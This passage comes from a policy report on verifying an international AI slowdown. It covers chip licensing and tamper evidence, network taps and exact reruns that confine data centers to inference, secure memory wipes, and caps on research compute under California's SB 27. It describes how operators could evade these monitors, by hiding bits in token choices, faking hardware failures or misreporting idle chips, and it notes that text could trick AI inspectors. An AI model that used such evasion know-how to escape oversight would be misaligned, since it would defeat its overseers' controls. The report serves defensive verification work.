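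If the bill passes, it could still help a future slowdown. The June text would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because treaty inspectors could use it later. But the record would not cover the chips that American companies use at home, which would most need monitoring in a domestic slowdown.

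### Old chips and slow replacements

Chips already in data centers have no license counters or guarantee processors. Chipmakers can add some functions with new firmware, such as location checks and better reporting, but they can't add a sealed enclosure that way. Owners could also refuse the update, since they control the machines.

Chips without the mechanism would become a smaller share of the total as computing capacity grew. If capacity doubled every year and all new chips had the mechanism, the old ones would make up about 6% of the total after four years. However, a treaty that also limited chip production would slow this decline. Even 6% could be enough to break a fixed cap, so inspectors would still have to find the old chips and monitor them by other means.

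The new designs would also take years to come into use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If the work began in early 2027, such chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. The companies that build frontier models believe they could automate AI research much sooner. A slowdown that began in the next few years would therefore have to rely on existing chips.

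O'Gara and colleagues argue that the long delay is a reason to start the research now, so that governments have the option later. Ansari adds that governments may lose their chance if they wait. A few governments can impose a new design only while chipmaking stays concentrated in a few companies. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and estimates of its progress range from generations behind recent Western designs to almost equal to them. If it catches up, American rules would no longer cover a large share of new chips, and China would have to require its own manufacturers to include the same mechanisms.

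### Owners with laboratories

A data center's owner can take its chips apart, so Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Ordinary companies would mostly look for mistakes in the firmware or the license check. Well-funded private groups could also physically tamper with individual chips. States have specialized laboratories that can open a chip and examine or alter its circuits.

Current chips offer little protection against the last two. The RAND researchers note that the H100's security features do not protect the chip itself from physical attack. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for one of Petrie's security blocks once engineers add defenses against interference. Intel's SGX, a protected area in ordinary processors, had repeated security flaws even though Intel designed it to keep secrets.

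The usual reply, that physical attacks take too long to matter, is a good argument about attacks that someone has to repeat on every chip. A laboratory that needed a day to alter one chip would need 27 years to alter 10,000. The argument does not apply to a firmware flaw, which an owner could exploit on thousands of machines at once, or to a state that secretly changes the design before the factory makes the chips. Ansari considers interference with the supply chain the more serious threat from states.

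Ansari proposes a lower standard, similar to the one nuclear inspectors use, which requires only that an attack leave evidence somebody can find later. Inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips, compare them with the published design and check their serial numbers against the register. This would deter a state that wanted to cheat while remaining in the agreement, but not one that was ready to leave, so inspections would have to be frequent enough for other states to respond in time.

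### Control over other people's chips

The ability to disable chips is dangerous in itself. A government could use it against political opponents or to damage a rival's economy. Large AI companies could persuade a regulator to refuse licenses to smaller competitors and universities. A thief who stole the signing key could sell licenses to anyone.

Requiring signatures from several governments makes such abuse harder, as does restricting the licenses to large clusters. The milder version, in which an unlicensed chip keeps 1% of its performance, would at least let owners save their data. But none of these measures would protect a country that depended on the chips if the whole group decided to cut it off. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for AI treaties, works with the consent of its members and can't switch off their reactors.

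Buyers abroad already suspect that American chips contain hidden controls. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, according to The Decoder, and Nvidia denies there are any. A law that required real off-switches would confirm the suspicion and encourage other countries to make their own chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls have a similar effect by speeding up innovation in the rival country.

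Petrie and colleagues would make the guarantee processor from open-source designs, so that any government could search them for hidden functions. A buyer would still have to check that the factory had followed the design, probably by destroying some chips. Rivals might find it easier to agree on monitoring equipment outside the chip, which each side could inspect or build itself.

Buyers might also accept controls in return for better chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks could let companies keep selling to countries that the United States might otherwise cut off for fear of smuggling. Such a deal could appeal to a country like Malaysia, but the United States is not offering it to China. According to The Business Times, another measure in the December defense bill aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

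## Data centers confined to inference or to approved models

Monitoring equipment outside the chips could let existing data centers keep serving customers during a slowdown while their owners prove that they are not training new models. Without such proof, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) by David (in Somerville), a blogger who claims no expertise. Better tools would let owners turn the data centers back on.

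A loose version of the rule would let the chips run any finished model but train none. A stricter version would let them run only approved models, such as those that have passed agreed tests. The stricter version is easier to check, because the verifier knows which weights should produce every answer. It also makes secret training less useful, because a company that trained a new model at a hidden site could not run it on the monitored chips, which would be most of its chips.

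### Why rerunning the work separates inference from training

A finished model's answer depends on its weights, the text it receives and the random numbers it uses to choose among likely tokens. Anyone who has all three can reproduce the answer with about as much computing as the first time. A million tokens of text take up only two or three megabytes. The weights of a newly trained model, by contrast, contain the results of weeks or months of computing. If a verifier can use approved weights and small inputs to regenerate everything that leaves a group of chips, no new model has left those chips.

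One detailed plan for doing this is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government that colludes with all its companies to hide forbidden work, and the verifier is a rival government that wants to steal the prover's model weights.

Neither side would trust a chip made by the other. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust to inspect nuclear weapons, but according to Cankaya they have not managed anything beyond extremely simple chips. In this plan, each side therefore uses its own processors and compares the results. The only parts that both must trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter, which is made of two glass fibers fused together and copies a light signal.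 Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope.

### One request, from the customer to the verdict

The plan relies on hash commitments. A hash function H turns data m of any length into a short string h = H(m), often 32 bytes long. Nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same h, or to recover m from h. A party that hands over h has therefore committed itself to m without revealing it. When it later reveals m, the verifier hashes m and compares the result with h. If the verifier might be able to guess m, the committing party adds a random number to m before hashing, so that the verifier can't confirm a guess by hashing it.

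Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to translate a letter. The request goes to a pod of a few hundred chips, which can exchange data with the outside only over cables fitted with network taps.

1. The request enters the pod and the translation leaves it over the same cable. The tap sees both as part of one stream, mixed with other customers' traffic, file transfers and maintenance commands.
2. The tap divides the stream into groups of packets, hashes each group and sends the verifier only the hashes.
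3. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and so confirms that the tap is leaking nothing else.
4. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list that matches the hashes to requests and records how the chips processed them.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the operator to account for them.
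6. The operator feeds the matching traffic into a sealed room inside the data center. The room contains three small computer clusters. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
7. Each cluster hashes the traffic to check that it is the original, finds the translation request in it and reruns the approved model.
8. The clusters compare their results. If they agree that everything matches, a message leaves the room that lists only the hashes they checked.

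The operator commits to its records before it knows which requests the verifier will check, so it can't prepare honest records for only those requests. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating operator would have to anticipate what that software might find.

The operator fails the challenge if it can't produce the traffic or if the traffic doesn't match the hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, either the manifest is false or there was a technical fault, and the parties investigate. If the clusters give different answers, no message leaves the room and the parties also investigate.

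Rerunning a large model takes fast commercial chips, which the verifier may not trust even in its own cluster. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple processor manage each chip. The processor gives the chip the request but not the answer the operator claims to have given, then compares that answer with the chip's. A corrupted chip can't fake a match because it never receives the operator's answer.

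Traffic can also carry hidden messages outside the text, in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore combine the tap with a gateway that overwrites these header fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the fields need random values, which whoever chose them could use to send messages. To prevent this, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them so that neither side can control the result.

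### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model adds a great many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides the model among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together).

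Two honest runs therefore give each possible next token a slightly different score. Both runs usually still produce the same token, but they may produce different ones when the top two scores are nearly equal. Everything after that point can then differ, because each token depends on the ones before it. A verifier who compared the two answers word for word would accuse honest operators.

DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), which Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, allows for this. The verifier runs the operator's whole claimed answer through a trusted copy of the model, using the operator's random seed. At each position, the verifier measures how close the trusted copy came to picking the claimed token. If "home" scores 8.30 and "house" scores 8.31, either is plausible, but if the claimed token scores 2.10, something is probably wrong. An early difference doesn't invalidate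 the rest of the comparison, because the trusted copy always continues from the operator's text. The check is also fast, since a model can process a finished text all at once instead of one token at a time.

The verifier adds up the gaps over many tokens and sets a threshold for the total. An honest operator's answers contain a few near-ties, while answers from a different model contain larger gaps. Cankaya notes that DiFR can even detect whether the operator used a compressed version of the right model, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

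A check that tolerates small differences lets an operator hide information in the choice between nearly equally likely tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a data center with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

A better solution would be to make the reruns exact. If the operator records the chip type, software, division of the model and batch size, the verifier can repeat the additions in the same order. Only the batch size changes while the system is running, so the operator need only log one extra whole number per step. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reruns on Qwen3 4B, a small public model, by imitating the original chips in software, though the program is not yet fast. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, has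 released code that makes a frontier model's output repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. It therefore looks possible to close most of this leak, though a verifier would still have to show that exact reruns work across a whole commercial data center.

### How many requests the verifier has to check

If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

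1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of requests doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks are as informative for a billion requests as for a million. Cankaya calculates the chances for several sample sizes:

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% is false | Chance of detection if 0.1% is false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
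| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

Repeated cheating is therefore risky even when the verifier checks few records. If an operator falsifies 0.1% of its records every day and the verifier makes 300 checks a day, the operator has a good chance of escaping detection for one day but only a 5% chance of escaping it for ten.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a false record and that all the work is recorded. The second assumption is much harder to satisfy. An operator that trained a model without recording any of the work would have no false records and would pass every check. The formula also gives every record equal weight, regardless of how much computing it represents. A single false record could conceal a long job, so the verifier should check large jobs more often than small ones.

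False alarms are a problem too. If software faults cause one check in a thousand to fail when no one has cheated, 300 checks a day will produce about two false alarms a week. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a deliberate violation. But if the parties got used to excusing faults, a cheater could pass off a violation as another fault. The parties would have to measure the normal rate of faults in advance and agree on how to investigate each one.

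Because so few checks are necessary, the operator might eventually not need the sealed room. It could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from the claimed model without revealing the weights or the conversation. Such proofs are very slow. The zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Even so, 100 chips could make about 11,000 such proofs a day. In a data center with 200,000 chips, a day without a failed proof would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of the requests were false. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same result. Cankaya treats this as a second option for now, partly because the proofs use whole-number arithmetic and nobody has yet reproduced a chip's exact rounding inside one.

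### Work that never reaches the record

The taps make it hard for the results of secret training to leave a pod unnoticed, though they don't prevent the training itself. The operator might also try to send results out by radio signals or over the power lines, so the verifier would need shielding, filters and deliberate noise. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

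But research results can be much smaller than a model. A secret experiment to learn which of two training methods works better produces a one-bit answer. Cankaya and colleagues describe this combination of hidden computing and very small signals as the remaining risk. They calculate that an operator could send about 1,000 bits a day just by choosing when to fake hardware failures. So although network taps would be good at stopping a new model from leaving the data center, they would be poor at stopping the results of an experiment.

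To catch the experiment itself, the verifier has to know whether the declared work explains how busy the chips were. Treaty inspectors would use the same compute accounting to enforce a training cap. Rerunning requests helps the verifier measure how much computing each one actually needed.

### Wiping the memory

The verifier can also destroy any secret work that has built up in a pod. An operator could falsely claim to have deleted everything, so the verifier uses a proof of secure erasure. It sends the server enough random data to fill all its memory, then asks for pieces from random places, with a short deadline for each reply. Random data can't be compressed, so a server that returns every piece on time has no room left for anything else. The operator then reloads the approved model through the tap.

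A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB of memory on the chips. Over a link that carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second, filling it takes

1,128 / 50 ≈ 23 seconds.

That leaves out the server's ordinary memory and its disks. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* puts the total for a full rack at about 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours over the same link.

Amodo therefore has the server generate the data itself from a short seed. This saves the transfer, but a cheat could keep only the seed and recompute each piece when the verifier asked for it. To prevent that, the method makes each piece a hash of several earlier pieces, so that recomputing one takes a long chain of hashes. If a server can compute r hashes a second and the deadline is T seconds, it can compute

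q = r × T

hashes before it has to reply. Every stored piece must need more than q. In Amodo's test, the main processor managed 40.9 million hashes a second and the deadline was one millisecond, so q was 40,900. Amodo set the minimum at 65,536.

However, the server has to compute many pieces and then discard them because they would be too easy to recompute. With one large chain for 130 GiB of memory (about 140 GB), the server would need to compute around 2,000 times as many hashes as it could store, and filling the memory would take more than 60 hours. Amodo Design greatly reduced this work by dividing the memory into small sections, each with its own chain. Based on measurements on an H200 server, it estimates that filling one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take about 43 minutes.

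The disks are much slower. A 1-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed down after the first 12 GiB and took about 95 minutes to fill. At that rate, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system would take about 24 hours, though writing to several drives at the same time might shorten this.

At these speeds, a weekly wipe would take up about 0.4% of an operator's computing time if it skipped the disks and about 14% if it included them. But an operator could still do a good deal of secret work in a week. A pod of 256 chips, each as fast as an H100 and running at 40% efficiency, could do about 6 × 10²² FLOP between wipes, more than half of what the MIRI treaty would allow for post-training a model.

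All the connected machines also have to be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move secret data between them to avoid the wipe. Some memory has to be left unwiped, because the server needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the wipe. Amodo Design expects to get this unwiped memory below 1 GiB, which is far too little for a frontier model but plenty for a new training program or the results of a year's experiments. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

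### Reinforcement learning

Inference is hardest to separate from training in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The improved model then makes new attempts. Producing the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment changes the weights.

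A developer could therefore run the attempts in an inference-only data center and adjust the weights on a much smaller number of hidden chips. If the attempts came from an approved model and the operator recorded them truthfully, every rerun would match the records. The list of approved models is still an obstacle, because the improved weights would not be on it. The developer would have to either keep training on the old model's attempts, which becomes less effective as the new model diverges from the old one, or run the new model secretly.

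*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judges that developers could probably work around basic constraints, because existing prototypes for verifying inference leave too much slack. It lists stricter measures that could probably gain at least a year if governments introduced them early enough:

- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the computing, so that secret attempts could use at most 5%;
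- memory wipes every few minutes, so that new weights would disappear before the inference servers had finished loading them;
- reruns exact enough to cut hidden messages in the output to less than 0.01% of its capacity, so that secret attempts could not leave through the taps.

Amodo Design's results suggest that the second measure is not yet feasible, because it requires a wipe every few minutes and each wipe takes 43 minutes. Even the ideal 23-second transfer, done every five minutes, would take up about 8% of the time, not counting the time needed to reload the model. Amodo plans to study partial wipes, which might change this.

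The third measure is closer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a leak of 0.1 bits per token, about 0.5% of what a token could carry. If both sources measure the leak in the same way, it has to shrink by a factor of 50, which exact reruns could achieve. An operator would then have to send 10,000 ordinary tokens to smuggle out one hidden token.

None of these measures stops a developer from openly generating attempts with an approved model and training on them elsewhere. The verifier can confirm that the model wrote the attempts, but can't see how they are used after they leave the data center. To prevent this, a rule would have to restrict what the inference is for, or inspectors would have to find the hidden chips used for the training.

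### Training spread over several sites

A developer might divide a secret training run among many pods or data centers so that each does only a small part. These sites would have to exchange weight updates, about 200 gigabytes each time for a model with 100 billion weights. A pod of 256 chips that serves customers at full speed sends out roughly 100 megabytes a second, most of it formatting around the words. One exchange would equal more than half an hour of the pod's normal output, and the operator would have to explain all of that traffic.

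Hiding the exchange in ordinary answers would be slow. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a whole data center could leak 40 million bits a second, at which rate one exchange would take about 11 hours. At 1,000 bits a second, it would take about 50 years. An 11-hour exchange is still a concern because newer training methods need few exchanges. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages entering a data center. Exact reruns are therefore important for stopping secret training across sites as well as theft of the weights.

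Approved training is harder to monitor than inference. A pod can serve customers largely independently of other pods, so a verifier can put a boundary around each one. The chips in a large training run depend on one another too closely for that. The boundary would have to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample the internal links, which are much faster than the external ones. If the run used several data centers, the verifier would also need to see the traffic between them.

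Amodo is still investigating whether engineers can split the light on the fastest internal links without weakening the signal too much. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya also leaves open whether manufacturers could make enough secure taps in time.

### Customers' conversations

The verifier in this scheme receives only hashes and a short result. The customer's conversation stays in the data center, even when the verifier challenges it. But the verifier's own computers read the conversation and the model's weights inside the sealed room, so that room needs stronger protection than the rest of the building. Cankaya warns that a leak of only a few bits could matter there. For example, a dishonest verifier could signal one bit each time it made its cluster disagree on purpose. The two sides would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

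The operator also has to keep its customers' messages for as long as the verifier may ask about them. In the worst case, a data center with 200,000 chips would produce about 7 petabytes of traffic a day. Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to cost a negligible amount compared with the data center. The operator could regenerate many of the answers instead of storing them, but it would still need to store the messages. Companies that promise to delete conversations would have to change their terms, and the archive would be a target for theft and court orders.

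A time limit on challenges, say 30 days, would reduce this problem, but the verifier could no longer examine old records with better software. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a rule that only restricts which models may run, because a rerun can show within days which model was used.

Checking what customers use a model for would intrude much further. Cankaya describes AI inspectors that would read the conversations inside the sealed room and report only a verdict. One published protocol allows only four answers: true, false, unsure and error. Such an inspector could make mistakes, and text in a conversation might trick it. An inference-only rule doesn't need an inspector, because the verifier can rerun a conversation without judging what it is about.

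### From the test rack to the data center

Cankaya wants a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and that engineers could install within weeks or months. Existing projects have tested parts of such a system on a small scale. Amodo Design is building an H200 pilot that will combine network taps with DiFR. Lucid Computing's test site uses H100 servers inside a research cluster. Its red team has authority over the test plan, so Lucid can't restrict the tests to attacks it expects to withstand.

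The gateway exists as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 billion. Other researchers have already used a commercial network switch to build a device that cleans packet headers at 100 billion bits a second, so the gap is less serious than it looks. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

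Memory wipes are at a similar stage. Amodo Design has run the whole procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, where it wiped more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and the attached drive. On the H200 server it measured how fast the hardware could fill its memory. Amodo had to correct its first published wipe times because the calculation left out part of the security requirement. Its list of remaining work includes:

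- writing to several disks at once, and using the AI chips to generate the data for them;
- fitting the drivers for the AI chips into a very small operating system, and finding a way to load that system onto data center machines;
- designing data centers that keep disks apart from the computing trays, so that a wipe can skip them.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, a team led by researchers at RAND, describe network taps as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. The others are security features in chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. The taps and sensors could work with existing chips, but the team expects that states could probably get around all the technical methods until research on them has progressed substantially.

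Cankaya proposes starting with a demonstration on an inference-only system. This is sensible because inference needs fewer and slower taps than training, and a company could run the demonstration on one pod while the rest of its data center operated as usual.

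## A cap on the share of computing spent on AI research

A cap on research compute would let an AI company keep doing research, but with a smaller share of its compute. This is milder than allowing its data centers to run only approved models, which would stop it from training altogether. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed a cap in two parts. First, AI companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute, in reports called verified compute allocation disclosures, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then shift compute away from capabilities research, mostly to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean published the plan quickly because they think time is short, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

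A cap on individual training runs leaves researchers free to improve their algorithms in smaller experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the resulting stock of unused improvements a "software overhang". Developers could apply all of these improvements at once when the government approved the next large run, and progress would jump. Rivals could also steal them in the meantime. A cap on research compute slows algorithmic improvement because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

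### From a log entry to a published share

Each company would start by building a database that accounts for every hour its AI chips run. Each entry would list the type of chip, the number of hours, the period and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and the datasets. Entries for inference would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. The company would also attach a transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to store any.

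AI agents complicate the log because they start jobs themselves. If an engineer asks an agent to improve a program and the agent launches 50 experiments, the agent's own inference and the experiments appear as separate entries. Larsen and Dean propose that each research entry identify the agent that started it and any further jobs and agents it started.

An hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one, so the company next converts all the hours into one unit, such as the H100-equivalent. The conversion ratio can change the result. Suppose a company uses 50,000 new chips for research and 150,000 H100s for customers. If a new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 100,000 / 250,000 = 40% of the total. If it counts as three, research takes 50%. Both ratios might be defensible, since a chip can be twice as fast at one kind of calculation and three times as fast at another. Under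 the proposal, companies would publish their ratios.

AI models and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Capabilities research includes training more capable models, experimenting with algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and running any internal inference that supports this work. Spare chips, chips that are out of service, and new racks not yet in use count as idle.

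The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects it classified as non-capabilities research. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be sampled. A project that took 10% of the compute in this category would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96% chance of appearing in a given report. One that took 1% would have a 26% chance, rising to about 95% over ten reports. A reader would still have to recognize from the description that the project was misclassified.

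Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would begin with the safety frameworks that SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, already requires. The figures could later move into financial disclosures, where misreporting carries real liability.

Finally, a third-party auditor checks the report. The auditor could rerun a sample of the jobs, but would also have to rule out undeclared compute, as Lifland points out.

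### A company before and after

Larsen and Dean illustrate the plan with a hypothetical company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that the company then trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the company's total for capabilities, which falls from 66% to 20%. This total includes serving customers if the company trains on their conversations, because those conversations also become training data. Larsen and Dean define such use as part of the customers' share, but the figures add up to 100% only if it is separate. They give 20% for the total and 19% for research, which leaves 1% for customer use that the company trains on.

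The example divides the freed compute roughly in proportion to what each use already had, so customer use, misuse classifiers and non-capabilities research all grow about 2.7-fold. A regulator who cared most about safety research could give it a much larger share.

### A delay of about a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI research) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to set up a more durable agreement, such as their own Plan A or the MIRI treaty.

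A simple model helps to show what such an estimate depends on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labor, by people or AI, and C is the compute available for research. A cut from 66% to 15% leaves C at 23% of its earlier level. If L stays the same, progress continues at 0.23^0.45, or about half its earlier speed. Two years of research would then achieve what one year did before.

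The cap would slow progress more if AI agents did most of the research, because they run on the same chips and their inference counts toward the cap. If they did all of it, L would shrink along with C, and progress would fall to 23% of its earlier speed. But the cap is a percentage, so the amount of research compute it allows grows as the company buys more chips. A company that doubled its total compute every year would regain its original amount of research compute in a little over two years.

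How much compute matters relative to labor is in dispute. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli replies that more productive researchers would have given Anthropic a strong incentive to expand their compute in proportion. In Greenblatt's formula, quadrupling labor alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labor and compute makes it four times as fast. After allowing for the added compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50% and concludes that the case for limiting research compute is stronger. This argument assumes that Anthropic acted on its incentive, and published disclosures would show whether it did.

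### Auditing under pressure

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong incentives to evade it. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even with those incentives.

Larsen and Dean distinguish seven kinds of attack on the figures. Most target the log, where jobs could be missing or falsely described. The two that worry them most are research on outside computers and capabilities research that the company files under another heading. Both can happen without an outright lie, since staff who have a target to meet may decide every doubtful case in their own favor. Larsen and Dean propose that the company state in each report that it does neither. They expect this to prompt a good deal of internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not signing something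 false. The statement would not help if the executives were lying, or if a group of employees deceived them.

If a 6% error means six percentage points of a company's total computing, a company that reports using 15% for AI research might really use 21%. With labor unchanged, Greenblatt's formula gives progress about 16% faster than the cap intends, and a slowdown could still work with an error of that size. The same error would be too large for a strict cap on training runs, because a large company could complete a forbidden run on 6% of its chips.

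A company could also evade the cap by reporting chips as idle while using them for research, because an idle chip leaves no work for an auditor to inspect. The hypothetical company reports 7% of its compute as idle, almost half as much as a 15% cap would allow for research. Power meters could help, since a busy chip draws much more electricity than an idle one.

Auditors would have to do much of this work under other rules too. Lifland argues that nearly every slowdown proposal short of switching off the chips needs verified disclosures. For example, a company required to monitor its agents could evade the rule by running unmonitored agents on chips that the auditor did not know about.

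### Where capabilities research ends

Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. They concede that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer but also more useful as a research assistant. Developers can learn from tests for dangerous abilities what a model is still bad at. Researchers using tools to look inside a model might find a more efficient way to train it.

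Under this broad definition, safety work with useful side effects competes with capabilities research for the same 15%, and a company under commercial pressure would probably cut the safety work first. A narrower definition would protect this work but make it easier for companies to relabel capabilities research as other research. In the example, non-capabilities research takes 11% of the compute after the reallocation. If a third of that research actually advanced capabilities, the company's true total would be almost 24% instead of 20%.

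Larsen and Dean say it matters little exactly where the line is drawn, as long as nobody can use non-capabilities compute in a way that greatly advances capabilities. That is the right standard, but auditors would have to judge what a project might lead to before seeing its results.

In August, Lifland and colleagues had proposed a way to avoid this judgment. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute, for example 25%, to "transparent" safety work. Auditors would check only that each company published all the code and results from this work, with limited exceptions. A company would gain little by using this compute for capabilities research, because its competitors could read the published work. Outsiders would also notice flagrant violations.

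Publication is much easier to check than purpose. But publishing a discovery does not stop it from speeding up the whole field, including in countries where the rule does not apply. Some safety work, such as a new method for getting past a model's safeguards, is also risky to publish. The exceptions would have to cover such work, and auditors would again have to judge what a project is for.

### Minimum shares and taxes

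The August proposal would also require companies to use a minimum share of their computing to serve customers, for example 70%. Together the two minimums leave 5% for unpublished research and everything else. A company with 7% of its chips idle could comply only if the rule excluded idle chips. The government would track AI progress with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and adjust the minimums accordingly. Ideally, the score would include some private tests that companies could not prepare for.

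If the rule sets a minimum share of computing for customers, people outside the company can confirm some of the figures. But the company has to find enough customers. It could do this by cutting its prices. It could also sell to startups that do AI research, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. Giving customers 2.7 times as much compute would also bring AI into workplaces faster, so slowing research this way could speed up job losses.

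An economic model gives a reason to doubt that customers should be favored. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator wants to minimize the risk of catastrophe, but limits how much service customers lose and how late each new capability arrives. If customers place enough value on reaching the end of the transition, the regulator should expand safety research by taking compute only from customers. If they value it less, the regulator should take some from capabilities research as well.

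With Gan's baseline figures, safety research paid for by customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research improves on this by less than one percentage point. The extra safety research removes about half of the cumulative hazard in both cases. A probability p corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − p), which falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

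That is a serious argument for giving safety research priority over customers for the freed compute, but a weaker one against slowing capabilities research. The model assumes that more compute for safety research reduces the danger at a certain rate, which nobody has measured, and its deadlines rule out the long delays that many supporters of a slowdown want.

A government could also tax research compute at a rate that rises with the amount a company uses, and keep a hard cap as a backstop. Companies would then drop their least valuable experiments first. But a company that thought it was about to gain a decisive lead would pay almost any tax, so in the most dangerous cases the government would have to rely mainly on the cap.

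A tax on inference would be relatively easy to collect, because providers already meter inference to bill for it. It could slow the replacement of workers by making AI labor more expensive, and the government could limit it to the most capable models so that simple uses stayed cheap. But it would do little to slow AI research, which is the purpose of the cap. If the tax applied only to sales, it could even shift compute back into research, because a company's own use of its models would become cheaper by comparison.

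### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), which contains many of these ideas. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsor the bill, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The most detailed analysis so far is *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who want the bill to pass and have advised the Secure AI Project on it.

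The cap would apply to "very large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting both compute and pay. SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ operations, as the National Law Review explains, so the new bill would reach models a tenth of that size. Its main provisions would take effect in stages:

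| Date | Provision |
|---|---|
| April 1, 2027 | A maximum share of compute for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents; a waiting period before a company may use a new model for this work |
| July 2027 | The state's Office of Emergency Services may limit the pace of progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of compute for safety |
| October 1, 2028 | Independent verification of the companies' compute figures |

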